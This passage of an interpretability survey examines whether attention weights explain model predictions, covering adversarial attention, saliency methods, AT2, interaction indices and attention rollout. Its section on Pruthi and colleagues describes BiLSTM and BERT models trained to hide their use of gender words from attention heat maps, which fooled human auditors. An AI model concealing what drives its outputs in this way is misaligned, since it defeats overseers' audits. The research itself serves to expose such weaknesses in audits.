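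Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones and retrained. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for distinguishing types of anaemia. On AG News it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and on 20 Newsgroups from 0.942 to 0.934. This undermines the shuffling and adversarial results on the two news datasets, because changing the weights will have little effect on a network that hardly needs them. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped both datasets from the later tests. But a heat map from such a classifier would still mislead readers, so the result limits what the news data can show without defending attention as an explanation there.

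They trained the same network from eight random starting points to find out how much the weights vary without an adversary. In the records of patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely between runs, so an adversary's ability to change them is less impressive. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable, and Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights lie well outside the ordinary variation.

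Wiegreffe and Pinter used a frozen-weights diagnostic to test whether attention weights are arbitrary. They took the attention weights that a trained BiLSTM had computed for each text and imposed them on a network that processes each word without its neighbours. They then trained the rest of that network and compared its F1 score with its scores under other attention weights.

| Weights imposed on the network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
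|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| None imposed; the network learns its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a BiLSTM trained as an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights helped the simpler network more than weights it learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. But this is mainly a result about the data. It shows that highly weighted words are useful for predicting the label, which could be true even if the BiLSTM made its own prediction from information stored elsewhere.

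The adversary in the last row is a complete network, trained to copy the predictions of an ordinary network *b* while moving its attention weights *α* away from those of *b*. For each text, the adversary *a* minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the two predictions, and KL measures how far the weights have moved. A larger *λ* puts more emphasis on moving the weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts.

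How much performance fell depended on the task. For diabetes, F1 was 0.775 at an average divergence of 0.409 but 0.690 at 0.646, which weakens the claim that weights can be changed freely. On IMDB, however, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and still scored 0.905. On SST the divergence could also exceed 0.6 with almost no loss of performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that misleading weights exist for some tasks but argued that the original search made them seem easier to find than they are, though their own results on the film reviews support Jain and Wallace.

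### Information in the hidden states

The adversary's weights were poor guides to the words on SST and IMDB, yet the adversary predicted well, possibly because it had moved the useful information into the hidden states it attended to. A later experiment fits this explanation, although the researchers drew a more optimistic conclusion.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) tested whether hidden states with higher attention weights share more information with the network's output. The researchers, a different group from the one that studied bracket matching, ranked the hidden states of each text by attention weight and pooled the states at each rank across the test set. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between the pooled states and the output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty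 about the other. They then compared the attention ranking with these estimates, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives the top ranks more influence.

The average correlation was 0.80 for additive attention, which Bahdanau's translation network used, but only 0.45 for dot-product attention, which transformers use. Additive attention on top of a BiLSTM reached 0.92. When the researchers froze the hidden states and retrained only the attention layer, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the weights and retrained everything else, the correlation fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 1.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attention layer therefore learns to pick out informative hidden states. Nearly equal weights, however, gave little indication of which state held more information.

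They repeated the measurement on networks trained as adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. The correlation dropped by no more than 0.09, which they took as a sign that attention is robust. But the adversaries' weights differed greatly from the originals, with a divergence of 0.664 on AG News. It is hard to see how both sets of weights could correctly identify the important words, though both could identify informative hidden states if each network stored the information in different places. The researchers acknowledged that their analysis connects the output to the hidden states and not to the input words.

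### Networks trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a network can hide its use of particular words. For each task they chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R=-\lambda\,\log(1-m)$$

Here *m* is the total attention weight on the impermissible words. The penalty is zero when *m* is zero and grows without limit as *m* approaches 1. The network can reduce the penalty either by ignoring these words or by using them in a way that does not show in the weights.

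In the table of results, "Words removed" is the accuracy of a network trained on texts without the impermissible words, which indicates how much the task depends on those words.

| Network and task | Attention on impermissible words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, surgeon or physician | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, surgeon or physician | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
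| BiLSTM, gender of a biography's subject | 96.8% → under 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| BiLSTM, sentiment with an irrelevant sentence added | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence, because accuracy would have fallen far below 100% if the network had stopped using the pronouns. In the last row, the whole film review counts as impermissible and only the irrelevant sentence is allowed. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy there, but BERT stayed above 90%.

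Pruthi and colleagues also found how the models still used information from the pronouns. When they set the attention weights on all pronouns to zero in the trained BiLSTM that predicted gender, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The hidden states of neighbouring words must already have contained the gender. A simpler network without context could not use neighbouring words in this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weights were zero. It had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny weight had a large effect. Norm-based analysis measures this gap between weight and contribution.

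The researchers then showed three graduate students heat maps from the occupation classifiers and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none of those with manipulated attention, even though both networks used gender. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary also hid the influence of gender but scored only 1.00, because they typically put all the weight on one uninformative word. The sample was small, although the three students agreed almost perfectly.

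Training could also hide the alignments in translation networks. On English-to-German translation, the ordinary network scored 24.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and placed 20.6% of its attention on the matching source words. A mild penalty on that attention reduced the share to 7.0% and the score only to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the share to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a network with uniform weights.

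The experiment shows that low attention is not proof that a model ignores a word, especially in an audit where the developer has a motive to hide the model's use of that word. It does not show that ordinary training produces misleading attention weights, because these networks were trained to produce them.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the literature that followed, identifies uniqueness as a strong point of disagreement between the two original papers. Jain and Wallace held that if quite different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights cannot be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

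Both positions make sense, but they concern different claims. Suppose a review contains "waste" and "awful", the two hidden states are identical, and the network gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.1. The network did compute its average with a weight of 0.8 on the state at "waste", and no alternative weights can refute that. But swapping the two weights would have produced the same prediction, so the prediction did not depend on "waste" receiving more weight than "awful". Most readers would infer from a heat map that it did, and Jain and Wallace's experiments undermine that inference.

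The two papers still disagree over which alternative attention weights count. Jain and Wallace allowed any weights, while Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed only weights that a single network could produce for every text. The restriction is reasonable for studying what training tends to produce. But an engineer trying to explain one prediction from a trained network needs to know what that network would do with a different input. Whether another network could have had different weights matters little for that purpose.

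Bibal and colleagues also report a challenge to using agreement with other explanation methods as a test of attention, a part of the original experiments that both sides had accepted. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME and several other methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. They concluded that agreement between methods should not be a test of an explanation. If they are right, the low correlations in the first table of this section are weaker evidence against attention as explanation, and direct tests such as Serrano and Smith's erasures should be given more weight.

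The kind of task also matters. According to the survey, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention in a single-text classifier works much like a gate, whereas changing the weights in tasks that relate two texts, such as translation, seriously harms performance. This is compatible with the results of Pruthi and colleagues, whose misaligned translation networks had adapted to their unusual weights during training. A finished network can depend heavily on its weights even though it could have learned the task with very different ones.

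### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why people were trying to defend attention as an explanation. They observed that most of the papers aimed to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, which is the purpose of saliency methods. Those methods follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one step of it. They also found it odd to judge attention by how well it matched gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

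They distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, while the gradient multiplied by the input measures saliency, the input's contribution to a given prediction. For $f=5x_1+2x_2$ with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=4$, the gradients are 5 and 2, but the contributions are 0 and 8. The output is more sensitive to $x_1$, although all of its value comes from $x_2$.

Gradients are easy to extract, as attention weights are. Bastings and Filippova point out that computing gradients takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also admit that some saliency methods give unreliable or unintuitive results, and that a list of scores for single words explains a complicated model only in a very narrow sense. They still consider it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a network. Their argument is strong if the goal is to know which words influenced a prediction,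 but it does not settle which saliency method to trust.

Bibal and colleagues replied that it would be useful if attention weights could also serve as explanations, since a network learns them anyway. They added that the debate had led to better methods. Neither reply shows that attention is the more faithful choice. A stronger reply would be a method that uses attention weights to predict what happens when parts of the input are removed.

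### Learning which heads to trust

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) built such a method for language models. These models have hundreds of attention heads, and averaging their weights gives good attributions for some models and very poor ones for others. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to the three distances in the model's answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave large weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

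The method, called AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. The sources are the parts of the input that might have influenced the output, for instance the sentences of a document. AT2 gives source *s* the score

$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to the source, summed over its tokens and averaged over the generated tokens. To fit the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, the researchers remove random sets of sources from a collection of training examples and record how the probability of the original output changes. They choose the coefficients that best predict these changes. A new text then needs no ablations, because the model has already computed its attention weights.

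The coefficients can reverse a ranking. Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.6 and source B 0.2, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. B ranks higher on a plain average, by 0.5 to 0.35. If the ablations give the first head a coefficient of 2 and the second 0.1, A ranks higher, by 1.21 to 0.48.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attributions in two ways. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the log-probability of the output when the *k* highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random removals, so it also tests the scores of less important sources. They report that AT2 matches methods that run many ablations for every text, with a fraction of the computation, even for models where averaging the heads fails. When they used AT2 to remove unimportant passages before a model answered questions from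 HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the answers improved.

Attention therefore has a more modest role than either side had in mind in 2019. The weights contain usable information about influence, but researchers need ablation to identify which heads provide it. Because the scores add up across sources, they also cannot represent a case where either of two sentences is enough to support the answer, which would change only if both were removed.

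### What deletion tests leave unproved

AT2 uses ablation as its ground truth, as does most recent work on the faithfulness of attention. In a common version, the deletion curve, an analyst removes the highest-scoring words first, plots the model's confidence after each removal and compares the curve with one for a random order. A steeper fall counts as evidence of faithfulness. In a graph attention network, the analyst removes edges instead of words.

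Bastings and Filippova point out that the model's confidence can fall because the damaged text is strange, not because an important word is gone. Comparing with random deletions helps only if both kinds of deletion leave equally strange texts. Deleting the verb and the main nouns may damage a sentence more than deleting five random words. In a graph attention network, deleting an edge also increases the weights on the node's remaining edges, because they must add up to 1. Part of the measured effect then comes from those larger weights.

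The number of words kept or deleted can also distort the result. Some tests keep only the highest-scoring words and check whether the prediction stays the same. Suppose a review has 20 words, and any one of four of them is enough for the correct prediction. Two words chosen at random include at least one of the four 37% of the time, five words 72%, and ten words 96%. A method that keeps every word above a fixed weight will keep more words when its weights are spread out, and may look more faithful for that reason alone. Tests that delete words have the same problem, since deleting more words usually harms the prediction more. A fair comparison uses the same number of words for all methods and includes a random selection of that size.

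Even a well-designed erasure test covers only the part of the model that it changes. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, present a forecasting model for irregular measurements such as those from intensive care, and state that attention-erasure tests verify the faithfulness of its interpretability. For each variable, the model stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. One attention branch works on the latest values and another on the slopes. The forecast is

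$$\hat y=x+\hat y_r+\hat y_s$$

where *x* is the variable's latest value and the other two terms come from the attention branches. Because the model adds *x* directly, erasing attention weights cannot remove its influence. If a patient's heart rate is steady, most of the forecast may come from this term, whatever the weights are.

In this model, the query depends only on which variable the model is forecasting. In the branch for latest values, the key depends only on how long ago a variable was measured and whether a measurement exists. The weight on heart rate is therefore the same at 60 beats per minute as at 160 if the measurement times are the same. The measured value enters through the value vector, so a large weight can't be a response to an alarming reading. Joshi and Hauskrecht also report that the attention patterns agree well with medical and other domain knowledge. This agreement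 makes the patterns plausible, but erasing weights cannot show that one vital sign affects another.

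## Whether attention shows that two inputs interact

Whether a model combines two inputs depends on how its output responds to them, and researchers can test this without looking at attention. Each attention weight belongs to a pair of positions, so a large weight can suggest that the model combines the two inputs even if it doesn't. For example, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a large weight between "never" and "fails" might suggest that a classifier treats them as a double negative.

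### Testing for an interaction with four runs

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define an interaction as non-additivity. Two inputs interact if the output is not the sum of one function that ignores the first input and another that ignores the second. To check a pair, an analyst runs the model four times, with each input either present (1) or set to a neutral baseline such as a blank (0), and computes the four-point difference:

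$$\Delta=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

Here f(1,1) − f(1,0) is the effect of adding the second input when the first is present, and f(0,1) − f(0,0) is its effect when the first is absent. Δ is the first difference minus the second. It is zero if the two inputs' effects simply add, positive if together they raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they raise it by less.

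Whether two inputs interact by this measure depends on the baseline and on the scale of the output. For the function ReLU($x_1+x_2$) with actual values of 1, a baseline of 0 gives Δ = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, but a baseline of −1 gives Δ = 2. The scale matters in a classifier whose raw score starts at 0 and rises by 2 for each of two words. Δ is 0 on the raw scores, but the probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone and 0.98 with both, so Δ is −0.28. Tsang and colleagues use the raw score.

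Δ describes a trained model, whereas the "feature interactions" of Dubbeldam and colleagues are dependencies in the data.

### Large weights without interaction, and interaction without large weights

Suppose an attention layer always gives two inputs the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and a linear readout passes on the average. The output is $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$, so

$$\Delta=1-0.9-0.1+0=0$$

The inputs do not interact, even though one of them has a very large weight.

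Now suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and a small network processes the average *z*. With two ReLU units it can compute

$$g(z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5)$$

The average is 0 when both inputs are absent, 0.5 when one is present and 1 when both are. The output is then 0, 1 and 0, which is the exclusive-or function: it is 1 only if exactly one input is present. Therefore

$$\Delta=0-1-1+0=-2$$

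The interaction between the two inputs is strong, but the attention weights are the same as in a network that only averages its inputs. This arrangement is common, because a feed-forward network follows every attention layer in a standard transformer.

### When the attention layer itself creates the interaction

Both examples keep the weights fixed, but a real attention layer computes them from the inputs. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, write the score that enters the softmax as a quadratic form,

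$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}S\,x_j}{\sqrt d}$$

where the matrix *S* combines the query and key matrices and *d* is the length of the token vectors. The score multiplies one input by the other. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, three of the four terms in Δ vanish, and the four-point difference of the score is the score itself. This is the best theoretical reason to expect attention to reveal interactions.

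An interaction in the score can reach the output even through a linear readout. Suppose the position of input 1 attends to the position of input 2 with a score of 2.2 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The only other position it can attend to is empty, with a score of 0 and a value of 0. The value at input 2's position is always 1, so the output equals the attention weight on that position. The softmax makes this weight 0.9 if both inputs are present and 0.5 otherwise, so Δ = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4.

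The attention map for the complete input shows a weight of 0.9, the same as for the averaging network, where Δ is zero. An analyst can tell the two networks apart only by changing the inputs and checking whether the weight changes.

Two words can also interact without attending to each other. Suppose a third position attends to both words and to an empty position. Before the softmax divides by the total, the weights are 4 for a present word and 1 for an absent word or the empty position. A present word has a value of 1, and everything else has a value of 0. The output is 0 with neither word, 4/6 with one and 8/9 with both, so Δ = 8/9 − 4/6 − 4/6 + 0 = −4/9. The third position's attention weights must sum to 1, so each word adds less when the other is present, whatever the attention weight between the two words.

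### Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians

When the steps from the baseline are small, dividing Δ by the product of the two step sizes approximates the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$. The Hessian is the table of these derivatives for all pairs of inputs. It is convenient to compute, but evaluating it only at the input can miss an interaction. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Even a smooth network that has learned exclusive-or may be flat around all four combinations of inputs.

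Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve the first problem by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. To solve the second, they build on integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves from a baseline $x'$ to the input *x* in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

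These scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Each score is itself a function of all the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method to it again, which shows how much of input *i*'s credit is due to input *j*. For two different inputs the result, called Integrated Hessians, is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\left(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

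The smooth formula $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ agrees with exclusive-or on all four combinations. When both inputs are present, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0, the same as when both are absent. Integrated Hessians gives each input a main effect of 0.5 and splits an interaction of −1 equally between $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$. These scores add up to the output of 0 because the interaction cancels the two main effects.

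But the interaction score of −1 is only half of Δ = −2. For a plain product, $x_1x_2$, the method assigns half of the output to main effects, although neither input has an effect alone. Its scores are therefore useful for finding the sign of an interaction and ranking pairs, but they do not measure non-additivity directly.

Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

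Janizek and colleagues also examined a model trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The model had learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which additional data supported. The extra data were necessary because, as they warn, these interactions affect the model's predictions but do not necessarily affect the cells' responses.

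### Averaging over the other inputs

When a model has more than two inputs, Δ for a pair can depend on which of the others are present. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, it is 1 for the first two inputs if the third is present and 0 if it is absent. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens developed in game theory in 1999, averages over all these contexts:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

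Here *S* is the set of other inputs that are present, |*S*| is its size, and *n* is the total number of inputs. Each set size gets the same total weight, so the index for the first two inputs of $x_1x_2x_3$ is 0.5. A variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, changes the average so that all scores add up to the change in the output.

The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs, and 20 inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. Janizek and colleagues tried a rough estimate from 200 random samples on a network with 500 inputs. They could not finish it for 1,000 examples, which they estimated would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods on small inputs but scaled much better to large ones.

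Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, avoids the average by checking each pair in only two contexts. All other inputs have either their actual values, *x*\*, or their baseline values, *x*′. With step sizes of 1, the strength of the interaction is

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\left(\Delta_{ij}(x^*)^2+\Delta_{ij}(x')^2\right)$$

Because pairs share most of their runs, testing 40 inputs takes 1,642 runs instead of about a trillion. The method then merges overlapping pairs. If "never" interacts with "fails" and "fails" interacts with "impress", the three words form one group.

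Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on simulated functions of 40 inputs. In three of the functions, some interactions appeared only when 20 inputs all had particular values. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the other methods, including both Shapley indices, did little better than guessing. But the researchers had designed these functions to suit the two contexts. On a function made of ordinary products, four of the five other methods also ranked the pairs perfectly. Archipelago would miss an interaction that occurs only if one further input is present and another is absent, because neither context contains that combination. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are unlikely.

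The strength of an interaction differs from the contribution of a group. Suppose "bad" alone changes a sentiment score from 0 to −2, "awful" does the same, and both together give −3. The interaction strength Δ is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. The pair's contribution is −3. After Archipelago detects an interaction, it reports the group's contribution.

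For BERT, these contributions correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of phrases, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. This comparison shows which scores look plausible as sentiment. The other two methods may still detect interactions well, since a positive interaction between two negative words is correct.

### Interactions in language models

A prompt of ordinary length has far too many words for an exhaustive search. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a method that handles about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier interaction indices stop at around 20. SPEX masks many subsets of the words or sentences and records one number each time, such as the score for a positive review or the likelihood of the model's original answer. It then approximates the output as a sum with one coefficient *F(T)* for each group of inputs *T*:

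$$f(S)=\sum_T(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

where *S* is the set of unmasked inputs. For a pair, the coefficient is one quarter of Δ, averaged over every combination of the other inputs. For exclusive-or it is therefore −0.5.

There are $2^n$ possible groups of $n$ inputs, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them having coefficients close to zero. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, so it can identify the groups with large coefficients from the pattern of outputs, without testing each group separately. The method can fail if many coefficients are large.

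Kang and colleagues measured how well the fitted formula predicted the model's output under new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score every input separately. Those methods gave positive credit to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX assigned that credit to the pair.

SPEX also helped diagnose an error by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In a version of the trolley problem, the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. But the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't establish it.

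On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than rival indices did. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list the necessary text and do not record which pieces must be combined, so these results are weaker evidence of interaction than they appear.

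SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain one output with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. When a group of inputs has a large coefficient, the smaller groups formed by dropping one member usually do too. This was true more than 80% of the time in 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. ProxySPEX therefore fits gradient-boosted trees, which learn such nested patterns easily, to the masked runs and computes the coefficients from the trees.

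Across four datasets, its formula predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per input. But the saving depends on the interactions being nested. Exclusive-or, for example, is not nested, because it has a large coefficient for the pair and none for either input alone. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that the trees perform worse on functions without nested interactions.

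### Attributing the output to attention links

SPEX and ProxySPEX do not use attention weights when they explain a text. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, instead apply integrated gradients to the weights themselves. They multiply all the weights in a layer by a number α, raise α from 0 to 1 and accumulate the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. For head *h*, with its table of weights $A_h$, the scores are

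$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

where *A* contains the tables of all heads in the layer, *F* is the model's output, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. In practice, Hao and colleagues add up the gradients at 20 steps. Below α = 1 the weights no longer add up to 1, so the method passes through states that never occur in normal operation.

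In one example, BERT had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another. As in the norm-based analysis, the links to the separator token had relatively large weights but contributed little. The links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other contributed most to the answer "contradiction".

Hao and colleagues then tested the attribution scores by removing attention heads. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the two highest-scoring heads from every layer, but remained high when they kept only those two. Ranking heads by their average attention weight separated important from unimportant heads much less clearly, so the attribution scores are the better guide to what BERT uses.

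Hao and colleagues call the scored links interactions, but their score measures how much a link contributes to the output, not non-additivity. In the averaging network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the link to the first input gets a score of 0.9 when both inputs are present, although the inputs don't interact (Δ is zero). In the exclusive-or network, the output is 0 at both ends of the path from α = 0 to α = 1, so the positive and negative gradients cancel and both links get a score of 0, although Δ is −2.

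An attack on BERT has the same limitation. Hao and colleagues took words from the highest-scoring links and inserted them into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of each pair reduced accuracy from 82.9% to 0.8% on examples where the first sentence implies the second. The words clearly have a strong effect on the model, but testing whether they interact would also require inserting each word alone to complete the four runs.

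### When a large weight is evidence

A weight can be evidence of an interaction without measuring it. For this, large weights have to be more common among interacting pairs than among other pairs. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the two kinds of pair pass a chosen threshold:

$$\frac{P(\text{interacts}\mid\text{passes})}{P(\text{does not}\mid\text{passes})}=\frac{P(\text{interacts})}{P(\text{does not})}\times\frac{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{interacts})}{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{does not})}$$

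Suppose that 5% of all pairs interact, and that 80% of interacting pairs and 40% of other pairs have attention weights that pass the threshold. Among 1,000 pairs, 40 of the 50 that interact pass, as do 380 of the 950 that do not. A passing pair therefore interacts with a probability of 40/420, or about 9.5%. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 2 and nearly doubles the probability of an interaction, but more than nine out of ten passing pairs are false alarms. A pair that fails the threshold still has a 1.7% chance of interacting.

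A pair that passes is more likely than not to interact only if interacting pairs pass more than 19 times as often as other pairs. If 80% of interacting pairs pass, no more than about 4% of the others can pass. Attention sinks make such a low rate harder to reach, because they give pairs large weights regardless of content. If leaving out the sinks reduced the share of non-interacting pairs that pass from 40% to 20%, without affecting the interacting pairs, the probability that a passing pair interacts would rise to 17%.

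Searching through several heads lowers the probability that an accepted pair interacts. Suppose an analyst accepts a pair if it passes in any of three heads, and the heads are independent and each has the original rates. Then 99% of interacting pairs pass, but so do 78% of pairs that don't interact, and the probability falls to about 6%. The smaller version of BERT has 144 heads, so an analyst who searches all of them will find a large weight in at least one for almost any pair.

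The rates in these examples are invented, but an analyst can measure the real ones by drawing a random sample of pairs, computing Δ for each in several contexts, and counting how many interacting and non-interacting pairs pass the threshold. The resulting ratio applies only to the model, kind of text and way of combining heads used in the measurement.

The ratio also applies only to interactions within the model. To use attention weights as evidence that two variables are dependent in the data, an analyst needs a separate ratio, measured against known dependencies. In simulations by Dubbeldam and colleagues, attention maps recovered these dependencies at a rate close to chance. A ratio near 1 would leave a 5% probability of dependence almost unchanged, even if the attention weight were large.

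## Building paths from weights and gradients

An attention weight links two positions within one layer, but an input usually reaches the output through many layers. To trace its route, researchers represent the model as a graph with a copy of every position in each layer, score the links between layers and combine those links into dependency paths. The methods below do this without intervening on the model. The meaning of a path's score depends on how each method scores a single link.

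### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, the simplest way to join weights across layers. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to each position's previous vector, so information can also pass through a layer by staying where it is. Rollout gives both routes equal shares. It averages the weights over the heads to get one table *A* per layer and replaces it with

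$$\hat A=0.5A+0.5I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which links every position only to itself. Multiplying the tables of all *L* layers gives the rollout:

$$R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

Multiplying the matrices takes the product of the link scores along each path and sums these products over all paths with the same start and end. The entry $R_{ij}$ is therefore the share of position *i* that rollout attributes to input token *j*.

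Suppose a model with two layers reads two tokens from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself. In layer one, the second token gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to itself. In layer two, it gives 0.5 to each. The rollout is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.55&0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token accounts for 0.55 of the second position, through two paths. One path stays at the first position in layer one and moves to the second in layer two, which contributes 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The other moves to the second position in layer one and stays there in layer two, which contributes 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

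If the first token's value vector in layer one is zero, layer one copies nothing from that token, however large the weight, and the 0.30 represents no transferred content. The first token still has an indirect effect, because the attention it receives leaves the second token a weight of only 0.2 for its own value. Rollout gives 0.55 either way, since its formula contains no value vectors. This error is especially likely with attention sinks, which have large weights and short value vectors. The formula also omits the feed-forward networks and cannot show that a token counts against an output.

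Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow between a position and an input token. In the example, the two paths from the first token carry 0.25 and 0.40 and share no link, so the token's flow is 0.65. The second token's flow is 0.60. The two values add up to more than 1 because the algorithm computes each token's flow separately, with the network's full capacity available each time, so flow values are not shares.

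Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared its attention scores with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They also tried the methods on DistilBERT, using 100 sentences from film reviews. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Score | Verb task, blanking out | Verb task, gradients | Film reviews, gradients |
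|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout through all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow through all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both methods improve on the raw weights of the last layer. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as rollout, so these results are weak evidence that joining the layers recovers real paths. On the film reviews, all the correlations are close to zero.

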